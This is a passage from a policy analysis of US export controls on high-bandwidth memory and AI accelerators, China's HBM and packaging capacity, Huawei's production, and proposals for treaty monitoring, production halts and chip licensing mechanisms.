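The confusion matters because the two rules were meant to work together. The foundry rule sets when a die is presumed to be a controlled AI chip, and the AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world. If BIS does not enforce the worldwide requirement, a foundry might send a presumed AI chip to an unapproved designer in a third country without needing a licence, and the presumption would make little difference to that shipment.

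John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on competition with China, raised this problem in an August 2026 letter (Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). He asked BIS to make clear that the foundry rule remained in effect and urged it to re-establish a separate worldwide licence requirement for exports from foundries and OSATs. The presumption would then matter wherever the dies were going.

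BIS has since closed part of the gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It restores earlier licence requirements for advanced computing items going to many countries, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered customers. The rule should make it harder for an unapproved designer in Singapore to obtain loose dies, but the licence requirement still does not apply worldwide.

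The November rule also limits how foundries and OSATs can overcome the presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Transistor attestations matter most for these designers, so packagers probably have less freedom to clear an unfamiliar customer's chips than under the original rule.

### What changes at the end of December 2026

The HBM licence requirement, License Exception HBM, the software-key clause and the foundry rule are in force as of early December 2026, but some related arrangements are about to change.

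A temporary general licence has allowed eligible companies to send HBM to China for assembly into products for users elsewhere. HBM that goes into certain less sensitive products, such as consumer electronics, can be used anywhere. BIS set the licence to expire on December 31, 2026. Unless BIS extends it, companies using it will have to use another exception or apply for individual licences. BIS reviews those applications with a presumption of approval for companies headquartered outside the restricted countries.

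Authorised designers also face a December 31, 2026 deadline. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to apply for approved status from April 13 to that date, partly to give BIS more time to process applications. After that, a designer will count as authorised only if it has applied, and only for 180 days after its application. Designers that do not apply will lose the easiest way to avoid the presumption, just after BIS has narrowed the alternatives. Foundries and packagers may therefore have to handle more chips that are presumed to be AI chips in 2027, including some that have nothing to do with AI.

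### What Congress is considering

Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) describes growing interest in new limits on chip exports. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so the three bills have a good chance of becoming law if they stay attached.

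The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of accelerators as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to introduce rules for tracking the location of exported AI chips or monitoring inventories of them. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls.

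As Faisal describes them, none of the bills sets new conditions on selling HBM or packaging accelerators. The MATCH Act could affect memory indirectly, since Chinese DRAM makers also depend on foreign equipment. The Chip Security Act would regulate how accelerators are monitored after export, but the Commerce Department would decide how to apply the requirement. A tracking system does not need to be able to disable a chip.

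Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reports that two senators, one from each party, asked the administration in June to stop TSMC and other contract manufacturers from making advanced AI chips for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS had recently clarified that selling finished chips to such subsidiaries required a licence. The senators' request concerned logic fabrication, but a rule that also covered packaging would apply to dies that a subsidiary had already obtained.

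## What have the HBM controls done to China's supply of AI chips?

The December 2024 controls have made HBM the scarcest component of Chinese accelerators. The shortage took more than a year to become severe because Chinese companies had stockpiled so much foreign memory beforehand. They are now using up the last of that stock, and Chinese memory makers can replace only a small part of it. Most of the evidence concerns Huawei, whose Ascend accelerators provide about 80 per cent of the AI computing power that China produces, according to Epoch AI.

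### How large the stockpile was

AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and Baidu bought about 6 million HBM stacks from Samsung before BIS announced the rule, and that Chinese companies bought 7 million more in the month before exporters had to comply. US officials had been signalling for nine months that controls were coming. Epoch AI values that final month's purchases at about $1.4 billion, or $200 a stack.

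*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) also counts 13 million stacks but divides them differently. It attributes 11.4 million to direct sales by Samsung, including the 7 million, and the rest to other suppliers and routes. By its figures, Samsung sold only about 4.4 million directly before the rule. Samsung had memory to spare because it had failed to win orders from Western accelerator designers. A grace period before a control takes effect is therefore riskier when a supplier has unsold output.

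The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, carries eight HBM stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. AI Frontiers gives this figure, but it assumes that every stack went into a 910C and that no package failed.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had 2.8 million HBM stacks left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the stacks, or 10.4 million. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 of the older 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but making them would have used 7.6 million if only 80 per cent of packages worked. With the same losses, the remaining stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

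Epoch AI thinks smuggled memory covered some of the 2025 production, which would have saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips. It expects Huawei to use up the rest of the stockpile in 2026. Patel and colleagues had expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. Both forecasts come from models, and nobody outside China has counted the HBM stacks. Liang (2026) reported in August that Huawei's Ascend 910C had sold out in China, which is consistent with a dwindling stockpile but could also reflect strong demand.

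The stockpile would be of limited use even if it were larger than Epoch AI estimates. It consists mostly of 8-layer HBM2E, which is too slow and holds too little data for the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's newest accelerator with HBM.

### What leakage shows about drafting

In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported that HBM stacks have kept reaching China inside packages that export rules classify as processors. BIS left this whole class of packages out of the HBM control partly to spare network chips, which are only a few of the products in it.

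A safer rule would cover any finished product containing HBM and exempt only product types that BIS had reviewed. It would cover a few harmless chips, because little HBM goes into anything except accelerators. A licensing mechanism would raise the same choice. If it were required only for packages above a certain computing performance, packages just below that threshold could contain HBM without the mechanism.

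Epoch AI roughly estimates that smuggled memory will go into about 80,000 Ascend accelerators in 2026. It calls the figure highly speculative because it infers the quantity from unusual increases in distributors' revenue. AI Frontiers recommends warning chip makers and packagers about suspicious orders, rewarding whistleblowers, and increasing BIS's budget by 60 per cent to $303 million.

### CXMT's progress

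Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had delayed its HBM3 to the second half of 2026. In August, Reuters' *Chinas CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips* relayed a report that CXMT was already making small quantities of HBM3E. Cambricon, a Chinese accelerator designer, and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head were testing it.

In October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. CXMT would have to make 2.3 to 3.5 times as much memory as SK Hynix to get the same usable output. One of the sources said that limited production would begin within two months, so the output reported in August was probably samples.

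CXMT's HBM3E also performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. If that result refers to bandwidth, CXMT's memory may be slightly too slow for the 950DT, which needs about 1,000 gigabytes per second from each of its four stacks to reach its advertised bandwidth. That is roughly halfway between typical HBM3 and HBM3E.

CXMT is going ahead because its customers have few alternatives. Reuters' sources said HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

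### Huawei's own HBM

In September 2025 Huawei announced that it would use its own HBM in the Ascend 950 series (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*). *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) notes that Huawei is shipping its own HBM but has not said who makes it, and that no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume.

Part of the explanation may be that some of this memory isn't HBM in the usual sense. Epoch AI thinks the first chip in the series, the 950PR, uses something closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. The chip has the same memory capacity as the 910C but half the bandwidth, and an apparent picture of it shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. Based on the faster 950DT's specifications and the available suppliers, Epoch AI assumes that most of that chip's stacks come from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company,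 XMC.

Huawei's research is more ambitious than its current products. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that the new design has twice the data-pin density of the South Korean companies' mass-produced memory. Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* says that Huawei and CXMT will present memory research at a leading chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027. A conference paper can show that Huawei's design is competitive, but CXMT's yields suggest that manufacturing is harder than design.

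### Gaps in the tool controls

CXMT still depends on foreign equipment, which the United States has restricted less thoroughly than HBM stacks. When BIS issued the HBM rule, it also added 140 companies to the Entity List, but not CXMT. AI Frontiers attributes this to lobbying by Japan on behalf of Tokyo Electron, a toolmaker that earned 45 per cent of its revenue in China. The equipment rules also exempt companies based in Japan and the Netherlands.

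Export controls on equipment for making HBM vary by tool and supplier. Epoch AI lists the tools that fill through-silicon vias as controlled. The controls apply to via-etching tools from the American company Lam Research but not to those from Tokyo Electron. Most equipment for bonding, dicing and inspection is uncontrolled.

CXMT also bought years' worth of tools in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT probably has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, but would then struggle to expand or move to newer generations. If so, the tool controls have hardly begun to limit its output. SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Epoch AI uses in its model, estimates that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

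### Chinese packaging

China is stronger in packaging than in memory. Foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly to JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to form vias in CXMT's wafers and stack the dies, work that the South Korean makers do themselves. In 2026, JCET showed an HBM3E packaging process with a bandwidth of 960 gigabytes per second per stack, according to Wccftech. Restrictions on CXMT alone would therefore miss some of the companies that turn its wafers into HBM.

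Chinese packagers also appear able to package HBM with logic dies in large numbers. If Epoch AI's production estimates are right, Huawei will need about 750,000 packages with HBM in 2026, and its suppliers presumably assemble most or all of them in China. They probably lose a much larger share of packages to defects than TSMC does. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80 per cent for the 910C, compared with more than 98 per cent for CoWoS. At that yield, a fifth of the HBM stacks would be lost, and HBM is the component China has most trouble obtaining.

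Packaging will have to improve for Huawei to meet its targets. Huawei plans to double the performance of its accelerators with each of the next two generations, but its foundry, SMIC, can offer only slightly denser circuits. Most of the gain will have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which make failures more likely.

### How many accelerators Huawei is making

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It arrived at the total by estimating each source of memory separately:

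| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Memory other than HBM, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only 16 per cent of the accelerators use Chinese HBM. The total number of accelerators matches Huawei's shipping plans as reported by the Wall Street Journal, but the share using HBM from each source is much less certain.

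Unit counts also make Huawei look stronger than it is. Epoch AI converts each chip's peak arithmetic speed into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, the leading accelerator of 2022. By this measure, Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's production for the year equals 23 million. Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent across Epoch AI's range of estimates.

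### Checking the February forecast

In AI Frontiers, Grunewald and Akula forecast that Chinese companies could make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for about 600,000 accelerators comparable to the H100. They assumed eight stacks per accelerator and that 70 per cent of finished packages would work.

The calculation works only if "dies" means stacks. Seven million stacks, at eight per package, would fill 875,000 packages, and 70 per cent of those would yield about 612,000 working accelerators. If "dies" meant individual memory dies, with eight in each stack, there would be only 875,000 stacks, enough for about 77,000 working accelerators.

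Epoch AI's estimate of actual production is much lower. The estimated 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM contain 960,000 stacks, and making them would require 1.2 million if a fifth of packages fail. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei gets about three-quarters of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, so the national total would be about 1.6 million stacks, less than a quarter of the forecast. The shortfall in accelerators is smaller, because a 950DT needs four stacks, while Grunewald and Akula assumed eight per accelerator. The 950DT has roughly the memory bandwidth of an H100 but half the arithmetic speed.

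Much of the difference may come from timing. Epoch AI treats CXMT's wafer figures as rates reached at the end of each year and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator. Without these two assumptions, its 2026 estimate would be four times as high, at roughly 6 million stacks, which is close to the February forecast. Grunewald and Akula may therefore have been about right on the capacity CXMT was installing but too early on when it would lead to finished chips.

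Even Epoch AI's figure could prove too high. CXMT had not begun limited production of HBM3E by late October, and Downing found no Chinese HBM in volume production a month later. Patel and colleagues' earlier forecast of about 2 million stacks and 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators looks closer to the outcome. They also expected Huawei could not make a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. That was too pessimistic, mainly because half of this year's Ascends don't use HBM.

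### What the permitted H200 sales added

Chinese companies can also obtain HBM legally inside a finished foreign accelerator. BIS eased its licensing policy for the H200 in January 2026, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible in July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August. Reportedly, each buyer was allowed up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

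Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter ending October 25. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It did not give a reason.

At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s, containing 480,000 stacks of HBM3E. These would equal about 80,000 H100s in peak arithmetic speed, and 240,000 950DTs would equal about 120,000. So one quarter of H200 sales would have supplied about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei gets from Chinese HBM in all of 2026. The real figure could differ considerably, because the price is a guess and some of the revenue may come from complete systems.

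There is little sign in 2026 that Chinese companies with access to US chips have stopped buying Huawei's, as supporters of the H200 sales hoped they would. The 910C sold out anyway, and Huawei could not have made many more HBM accelerators without more memory. The sales probably eased the shortage for a few large buyers without reducing Huawei's output. They could have affected Huawei more if they had continued until CXMT's production caught up.

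### Is HBM the tightest limit?

There is good evidence that HBM is now the bottleneck in Chinese accelerator production. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025, instead of 805,000, with enough HBM for all the available logic dies. They also report that during trade talks, China asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

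Rising prices also suggest that supply is tight. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei's quoted price for a 950DT card rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), and that Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) adds that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as its supply of chips tightened. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, at which it would match the memory bandwidth per dollar of Nvidia's B300. At $37,000, it would offer only about half as much.

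It is harder to establish how much of the shortage the controls caused. HBM is scarce everywhere in 2026, and Chinese designers would have had to compete with Nvidia for it even without the controls. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM. Those chips would need 40 million stacks, about three times the stockpile, in a year when all three major HBM makers have sold out. The controls have probably kept Huawei from making a great many accelerators, but fewer than that estimate implies.

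### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls are hard to enforce, encourage Chinese companies to adapt, and will fail if they depend on a single chokepoint. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that built competitive models with limited hardware. That example concerns how much computing power China needs, not whether HBM limits the number of chips it can make. The leakage and Huawei's switch to other memory do support the broader argument about adaptation. But Epoch AI's estimate already includes both, and Huawei still produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

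The controls have given CXMT a protected market. A memory maker with yields of 20 to 30 per cent would struggle to win customers if they could buy from SK Hynix instead, and testing with Cambricon and T-Head gives CXMT the experience it needs to improve. But China's effort to make HBM began before the rule. CXMT started developing HBM3E as early as 2024, and the state investment fund that put $2 billion into the company was set up in May of that year. The United States was already signalling HBM controls by then and had restricted accelerators since 2022, so it is impossible to tell from these dates what CXMT would have done in an open market.

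The controls can cause a shortage now and also help Chinese suppliers later, so it matters how long the shortage lasts. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's production with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028, Nvidia has only 11 times as much usable HBM but gets 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total is still about 100 times Huawei's. By then, Huawei's weaker logic dies will limit it almost as much as its shortage of memory.

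Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030 without any memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but that would be between half and three-quarters of what Nvidia is producing in 2026.

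## What do proposals to monitor or pause AI ask of memory makers and packagers?

Some researchers want governments to be able to slow or stop AI development, and several have worked out what an international agreement to do so would need. Their proposals often rely on the fact that few companies make HBM or package accelerators. The researchers would use this concentration mainly to count new accelerators or halt production, and they write much less about using it to ensure that every new accelerator has a licensing mechanism.

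Each goal requires something different from a memory maker or packager. Counting requires reliable records, and halting production requires the power to close a line. Enforcing a licensing mechanism requires a way to check the chip itself.

### Counting new accelerators

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, has drafted a treaty that covers both memory production and packaging. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit AI training until developers could safely build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every cognitive task.

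Under the draft, inspectors would track each new accelerator from fabrication until it is installed in a declared data centre. They would monitor HBM fabrication, logic fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. Scher and colleagues leave the monitoring methods to an annex they do not supply, so the draft does not specify what records SK Hynix or TSMC would have to keep.

Memory makers would also face limits on research. The draft restricts advances in the fabrication of AI chips and their components, which would presumably include faster HBM. The coalition could supervise or prohibit that work. The draft also bans salvaging parts from discarded accelerators without permission, so owners could not freely remove the HBM for reuse.

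In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international agreements. They conclude that governments could track new chips because so few companies supply packaging, HBM, advanced logic and lithography machines. They consider this technically sufficient today, but do not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles.

They also point out that no other packager matches TSMC's scale or yield, but even a very small packaging line could supply a secret programme. Inspectors would therefore also have to cover smaller packagers, including those in China that already work for Huawei.

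*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking manufacturing equipment. The regulated items would include hybrid bonding machines and the equipment for making HBM and CoWoS packages. Suppliers would declare each transfer, and inspectors would audit the records. Tracking machines would involve far fewer items than tracking the memory stacks they produce, and discovering an undeclared delivery could reveal a secret plant before it produced anything.

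Tracking hybrid bonders would achieve little at present, because memory makers still join HBM layers with bumps. The register would need to include the tools that etch vias and the bonders now in use, and CXMT already has a large stock of tools. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose a global registry in which chip manufacturers and their suppliers report production and sales. Memory makers could report to it, but the proposal does not describe how to match their stacks to finished accelerators.

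### Halting production

The draft treaty would halt AI chip production at any plant that inspectors could not track. The coalition could also cap annual output, so that no country could stockpile accelerators and then leave the agreement. If monitoring proved impossible, Scher and colleagues would consider banning all new AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a halt as the last resort, and they think it is feasible because few plants are involved.

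The quickest way to stop production would be to close the packaging lines, which would cut off new accelerators in about two months, half the time it would take at the foundry. Stopping work on new HBM wafers would take longer because HBM4 takes more than six months to make, but a ban on delivering finished stacks would stop packaging as soon as the packagers used up their stock of them.

If a halt covered only packaging, foundries and memory makers could keep producing components. A country that stockpiled them and then left the agreement could turn them into accelerators within weeks. An effective halt would also have to cover the production of HBM and logic dies, or require that they be kept in monitored storage.

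*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a chip factory has shut down. This would work poorly for HBM, because a memory plant could stop making it, continue to produce ordinary DRAM for phones and servers, and look much the same from outside. Inspectors would have to confirm that the equipment for making vias and stacking dies was idle.

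Halting production also does not affect accelerators that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million AI chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch AI has traced to the companies that own them. Memory makers and packagers have no control over these chips.

### Requiring a licensing mechanism

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggests in *d/acc* a way to switch off accelerators after they are sold. He would start with legal liability for harm caused by AI. If governments needed something stronger, he would want them to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years.

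Under one proposal, manufacturers would equip industrial-scale AI hardware with a trusted chip that let the hardware run only if it received three signatures every week. The signatures would come from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not stop one customer's hardware while letting another's run.

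The bodies could cut computing power by 90 per cent only if at least 90 per cent of it had the mechanism. If every new accelerator had the mechanism from a certain date, the world's computing power doubled each year, and nobody retired or modified older chips, those older chips would fall to 10 per cent of the total in a little over three years and to 1 per cent in between six and seven years. Chips from manufacturers outside the scheme would add to the uncontrolled share. Huawei's output alone would probably make the 99 per cent target unachievable, though not the 90 per cent one.

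Buterin says that random inspection could verify the scheme, but he does not say at which production stage anyone would check for the trusted chip, and he does not mention memory makers or packagers. The sample could be small. If 1 per cent of a large batch lacked the chip, an inspector who tested 300 randomly chosen accelerators would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such accelerator. If 10 per cent lacked it, 29 tests would give about the same chance.

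A packaging line would be a convenient place to take this sample, because accelerators pass through it before going to buyers around the world. Checking for HBM could also help separate industrial hardware from consumer products, since few consumer products contain it, but this check would miss accelerators that use other memory.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* comes closer to proposing a production check. Its measures for chip manufacturing include requiring new AI chips to have hardware-enabled governance mechanisms (a broad category that includes licensing) and verifying that the chips have them. But the list does not name HBM or packaging as the place to check.

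*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses chips that report their own location. This works only if manufacturers install the correct mechanism and protect it from tampering. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it report a false location. A complete count of the chips would not reveal whether a mechanism was wrongly installed or had been tampered with.

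Al Ramiah and colleagues propose licences that let a chip perform a fixed amount of computation before it needs a new licence. They expect governments would have to require manufacturers to include this feature, but they do not connect it to their plan for tracking HBM and packaging equipment. The draft treaty lists remote deactivation among the ways to monitor chips in data centres, but does not require chips to have it before they are packaged or sold.

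In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, six include firmware-based licensing or a kill switch, and six include tracking of chip production. This comparison, too, separates the two kinds of measure, treating licensing and kill switches as controls on chips already being monitored and production tracking as a way to bring new chips under monitoring. None of its categories covers a packager that refuses to assemble a chip that lacks licensing or a kill switch.

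The gap may exist partly because the technology is not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they would rely on inspectors with physical access to the chips.

### How many stacks could go missing?

The current US exception for old HBM treats a discrepancy of more than 1 per cent as a warning sign. That tolerance would be far too large for a worldwide agreement.

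I-Connect007's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* reports a TrendForce forecast that HBM shipments would exceed 30 billion gigabits in 2026, or 3.75 billion gigabytes. If every stack held 36 gigabytes, as in Nvidia's B300, this would be about 104 million stacks, and 1 per cent of them would be enough for about 130,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. At 24 gigabytes per stack, the total would be about 156 million stacks, and 1 per cent would be enough for about 195,000 such accelerators.

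The draft treaty would prohibit unmonitored clusters with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Five B300s, which contain 40 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, would exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Forty missing stacks would therefore be enough for one illegal cluster, and 1.04 million for 26,000 clusters.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for a single training run. On the same assumptions, 130,000 H100s would take about two hours if their owner could connect them efficiently, and B300s are faster.

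A treaty could base its tolerance on the size of data centre that governments can find by other means. Koopmanschap and Barten think that most facilities with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s are detectable if nobody deliberately hides them, but that smaller ones are much harder to find. Even if each accelerator were only as powerful as an H100, 10,000 of them would need 80,000 stacks, or about 0.08 per cent of the year's production. A tolerance at that level would still leave enough stacks for many small clusters.

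Honest companies could not meet such a limit if inspectors counted only working accelerators. With a packaging yield of 98 per cent, failed packages alone would use up about 2 million stacks a year. The draft treaty's rule for finished chips could solve this problem. Under that rule, owners must treat a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. If memory makers gave each stack a serial number and packagers kept their scrap for inspection, only unexplained losses would count towards the limit.

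The limit should also be an annual number of stacks for each country, because if it were a percentage for each shipment, a cheating company could take slightly less than the permitted amount every time.

Even a perfect count of declared stacks would miss any that a memory maker hid by under-reporting how many worked. Suppose a company tried to make 10 million stacks and reported that 70 per cent worked, when the true figure was 71 per cent. It would have 100,000 undeclared stacks, enough for 12,500 accelerators with eight stacks each. Inspectors could detect the false report only by checking the maker's test results and scrap.

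### What inspectors could establish

Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which allowed inspectors to monitor the gates of former missile plants for 13 years. Inspectors could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and sometimes X-ray them. HBM is much easier to hide than a missile. Without their trays, 80,000 HBM3E stacks would take up about 7 litres and fit in a small backpack.

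Inspectors would therefore need access to the production lines, where they might learn trade secrets. A treaty led by the United States and China could bring Chinese inspectors into SK Hynix's factories, and CXMT would benefit from knowing how SK Hynix arranges its vias and achieves its yields. Cameras and seals could reduce this risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. But inspectors would still need to know the yields to count HBM accurately.

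Taiwan's political status is another complication, since TSMC does most of its packaging there. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

With this access, inspectors could answer different questions at each stage:

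| Question | At a memory plant | At a packaging line |
|---|---|---|
| How many HBM stacks did the industry make? | They could count the plant's output by checking wafers, test results and scrap | They could count only the stacks that arrived |
| How many accelerators did it make? | They could calculate an upper limit | They could count the line's output directly |
| Who received them? | They could identify the first buyer of each stack | They could identify the company that ordered each package |
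| Do the accelerators have a licensing mechanism? | They could not tell from ordinary stacks | They could test samples, with the designer's help |
| Is there a secret plant elsewhere? | Missing wafers or tools might suggest one | Missing stacks or logic dies might suggest one |

Inspectors at a packaging plant could not confirm a licensing mechanism by visual checks alone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a chip's outward characteristics reveal little about its function. An inspector could X-ray a package to count its stacks and measure the logic die, but two dies of the same size could have different circuits. A better test would be to switch on a sample without a valid operating licence. If the accelerator ran normally, the mechanism would be missing or broken. An accelerator that did not run could still have a hidden bypass, or the designer could install different firmware after the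 inspection.

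## Could a licensing mechanism be built into the memory or the package?

The most detailed published designs for a licensing mechanism put it in the accelerator's logic die or its firmware, so the accelerator's designer has to include it. If the mechanism could go in the HBM stack or the package instead, a memory maker or packager might be able to add it without relying on the designer.

### How offline licensing works

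The usual proposal for operating licences is offline licensing. The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can carry messages between the chip and the licensing authority by any route, even on a storage device. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes roughly these steps:

1. The chip generates a fresh random number, and its owner sends the number to the authority.
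2. If the authority approves, it signs the number with a private key, a secret code that it keeps to itself. The signed number is the operating licence.
3. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. A public key can confirm a signature but cannot create one, so an owner who read it from the chip could not forge a licence.
4. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
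5. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

An owner cannot use a licence twice, because each one is valid for a single random number. The numbers are 128 bits long, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A million chips making 2,000 requests a day each for five years would use fewer than four trillion of them, so a repeat is practically impossible.

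To switch a chip off, the authority only has to stop issuing licences. It doesn't have to send a signal, so this works even if a smuggled chip is in an unknown place with no network connection. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a restart does not restore it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to measure the allowance, including arithmetic operations, memory transfers, energy and clock cycles. Clock cycles are the simplest. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives an example of a licence for 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 gigahertz.

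A chip without a valid licence could also slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal in which the chip's performance would fall to 1 per cent of normal. Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor, is a commercial precedent. It shows that companies can sell licensed hardware, but not that the lock would withstand a government with physical access to thousands of chips.

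### Signatures from several authorities

Anyone who stole the authority's private key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie's 2024 design therefore allows for several regulators, or a set fraction of them such as two-thirds, to sign each licence.

With nine authorities and a two-thirds rule, a chip would need six valid signatures. A thief would have to steal six keys to forge a licence, and the system would keep working if three authorities were unavailable. But any four authorities could stop the chips by refusing to sign a renewal.

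The chip could store all nine public keys and count the valid signatures. Alternatively, the authorities could use a joint procedure that produces a single signature only if enough of them take part. This would need a smaller circuit, but an inspector could not tell from the chip how many authorities had to agree.

Wiring the public keys into the circuit protects them from later changes but also prevents anyone from replacing an authority on chips already made. If a government left the agreement, its key would remain valid in those chips. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches to limit the damage from a theft, and keeping backups in several places, since losing every copy would permanently disable the chips.

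Ansari rates multi-party control as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear how the parties would manage their keys or what would happen if one of them failed to respond.

### Thousands of locks in one logic die

Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small security blocks through the logic die, so that an attacker has to defeat more than a single lock. Each block generates its own random number, checks its own licence and controls a small but essential function, such as a switch that routes data left or right. When a block's allowance runs out, its function stops, and the accelerator can no longer calculate correctly.

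To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The designer can make this harder by placing the transistors that check the licence right next to the ones they control.

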